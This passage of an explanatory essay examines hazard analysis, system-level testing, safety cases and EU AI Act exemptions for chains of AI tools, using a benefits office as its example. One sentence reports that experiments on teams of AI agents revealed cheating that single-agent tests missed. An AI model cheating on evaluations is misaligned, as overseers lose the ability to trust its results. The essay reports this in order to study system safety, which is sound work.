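Rismani and her coauthors found only a few earlier uses of STPA on AI, so they tried it on three kinds of system. One was a model under development in the Netherlands that estimates whether a premature baby is about to develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, and a clinician makes the decisions. Another, in Canada, learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes and injects it without human involvement. The third kind was image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

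The researchers concluded that STPA's main steps work for AI but need adapting, because some models are opaque, act autonomously or produce widely varying output. They wrote a guideline for adapting them. In their experience, the method helped them find hazards that build up from several separate problems, and trace each harm to people who could reduce it.

Gathering the information took a lot of work in two cases. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The sepsis study took less work because she could rely on one meeting and a published paper. A benefits office could probably do any of this work for a system that serves 200,000 households, but a small company might not be able to do it for every tool.

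This is encouraging evidence that people can apply STPA to AI, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents harm. The researchers chose projects partly because they could work closely with the developers, and they judged the method by their own experience. Another team might find different hazards. An office that buys its tools from several suppliers may have much less access to the developers.

The results also depend on where the analysts draw the boundary. If they draw it around the benefits office, they may never notice that the city's housing department also uses the fraud scores. People also have to agree on what counts as a loss, which is harder for benefits than for plane crashes. Claimants and taxpayers may disagree about how much overpayment is acceptable to avoid wrongly stopping one person's benefits.

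### Testing the assembled system

According to the National Academies, engineers who use learned components rely on tests because they can't prove that a component is correct without an exact specification of its job. Mathematicians can prove that small changes to an image won't affect a network's answer, but these proofs cover few kinds of change and don't scale to large networks. Testers therefore have to estimate error rates and look for weaknesses such as poor performance in rare conditions.

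Good test results may not carry over to new surroundings. A medical model trained at a university hospital may do worse at one that treats mostly veterans, because conditions that were rare in training are common there. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, developers of a self-driving car have to collect data on it, retrain the perception model and perhaps change how the car plans its path. Each change is a reason to test the whole system again, not only the part that changed.

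Testers can check the benefits office as a whole by sending invented claimants through it. One has moved, another is in the hospital, and a third has a travel allowance. Each test follows a claim until the money arrives or fails to arrive, so it also covers the letter, the deadline and the caseworkers.

Testers can check twenty on-off features without trying every combination, which would be impractical. Each test covers one setting of every group of three features, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover every setting of every such group. These tests would find the combination of letter, clock and frozen address, though they could miss a problem that needs four features. The method doesn't work for language, because nobody can list everything a claimant might write.

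### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every claim. Developers of self-driving cars can follow UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case and expects developers to keep it up to date.

The benefits office might start with the claim that no eligible person loses a payment before a caseworker has read the file. To support it, the office would need evidence that the payment software enforces the rule and that staff can't bypass it. It would also need evidence that caseworkers read the files they open, which it could get by planting errors in some files and checking whether caseworkers catch them. The classifier's accuracy score wouldn't support any of these claims. A safety case for a chain is useful because it makes the developers state what they are relying on.

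People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe instead of reasons to doubt it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

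Researchers have made more proposals for groups of AI agents than they have tried. Vaid's experiments in effect tested whole teams and revealed cheating that tests of single agents would have missed. Bensalem and colleagues' contracts for a care robot are still only a proposal, as is Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion to monitor networks for abilities that no member has alone. Run-time assurance and safety cases have long records in engineering, though mostly for machines rather than for decisions about people.

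### The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

All these methods examine what the parts of a system do together. Lawmakers often regulate the parts separately, because a product is easier to define and inspect than a set of connections.

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Providers, who develop these systems or put their name on them, must manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. But Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

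| Condition | Example that may qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents, or labeling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Pointing out contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking past benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
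| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Showing a caseworker the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The exemptions are meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasons before selling it or putting it into service. Authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

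No system qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health, reliability or behavior. The benefits office's classifier does this when it scores how closely a claimant's discrepancy resembles past overpayments. The rule also protects employees. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics is profiling the recruiters, so it can't be exempt.

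### Human review and the draft guidelines

The Commission rejects the simplest version of premise 4. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. A tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a caseworker decides every flagged case, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny and delay. The DWP's classifier works similarly and would probably be high-risk in the EU.

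But some of the exemptions still depend on human review. A tool that summarizes medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. Reading the reports reduces the time the summary saves, but if caseworkers rely on the summary instead, it may well influence the decision. Stein warns, in a review of the research, that people get used to trusting summaries.

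Translation errors are even harder to catch than errors in a summary. A caseworker can check a summary against the original, but one who needs a translation usually can't read the original. The Commission exempts tools that translate applications, on the grounds that translation is unavoidable but doesn't decide eligibility. But if a claimant writes that she is separated from her husband and the tool translates this as "married", the office may count his income and refuse her.

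The draft is stricter about systems that work together. If several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission would treat them as one system. The combination can then be high-risk even if some of its parts would be exempt alone. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A procedural tool can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines a case.

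This comes close to rejecting premise 3 in law, and it is the right approach for chains. But it isn't settled law yet, since the European Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the consultation on the draft ran until July 23, 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

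### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the four conditions and the profiling rule as they were. Its biggest effect on high-risk systems is delay:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as public benefits and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

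The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk systems already in use on the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

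The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they consider exempt. The law firm Freshfields explains that the proposal was dropped during negotiations, so providers must still enter these systems in an EU database. But they no longer have to summarize why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where it is available, as they did under the earlier version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must still keep their full assessment and show it to authorities on request. A benefits office that looks up a tool in the database will see which condition the provider relied on but not the reasoning.

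The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component in a product. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This test covers failures, so it could miss software that causes a crash while working as designed, as the Mars Polar Lander's did. The gap may be small in practice, because most components that can cause an accident while working properly could also cause one by failing.

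### The case for the exemption

Without the exemption, a company that sells translation software to a benefits office would have the same duties as one that sells software to decide who gets benefits. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and most companies in the EU are small. If small suppliers left the market, claimants who don't speak the local language might wait weeks for a human translator.

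The exemption may also encourage better design. A developer who leaves out a recommendation or a risk score can avoid most of the high-risk rules, and so has a commercial reason to leave those judgments to caseworkers. Regulators also have limited staff, who can do more good inspecting fraud classifiers than software that finds duplicate documents.

These are good reasons not to regulate every tool as if it made the final decision, but they are less convincing once an organization connects the tools.

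### Several exempt tools in one chain

Suppose the benefits office replaces its classifier with a fixed rule that any discrepancy above $300 triggers a letter. It then buys three AI tools from different suppliers. One extracts pay figures from payslips, one returns incomplete forms to claimants, and one translates claimants' replies. Ordinary software compares the figures and stops a payment if no complete reply arrives within 21 days.

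Each AI tool resembles one that the Commission would exempt, and none scores or profiles anybody. But a misread payslip can trigger a letter, and a returned form can make a claimant miss the deadline. Together, the tools and the deadline can end a payment before a caseworker has read the file, much as a regulated eligibility system might.

The draft's rule on combined systems would probably cover this chain, because the payslip figures and the returned forms materially influence what happens to each claimant. But somebody has to notice that the tools have been combined. Each supplier assesses its own tool before selling it, based on the use it intends, and may not know what the office will connect to it.

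The office could become legally responsible as a provider if it changes a tool's intended purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk. It may not realize that connecting three approved products could have this effect, and the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on the question. As a provider, the office would need information from its suppliers. Under the amended Act, an original supplier must give a new provider documentation, technical access and information about known limitations, and can be fined for refusing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its tool into a high-risk system.

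The software that stops the payment may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Michigan's rule-based fraud software would probably have fallen outside the Act, despite the harm it did.

The EU could reduce the risk by making the organization that connects the tools assess the whole chain, including its ordinary software. For a simple chain, the assessment could be short, with the office identifying what can end a payment and who sees the case before that happens. The current database doesn't contain this information because its entries describe separate systems rather than the connections a customer makes between them, so an inspector would have to start from a stopped payment and work backward.
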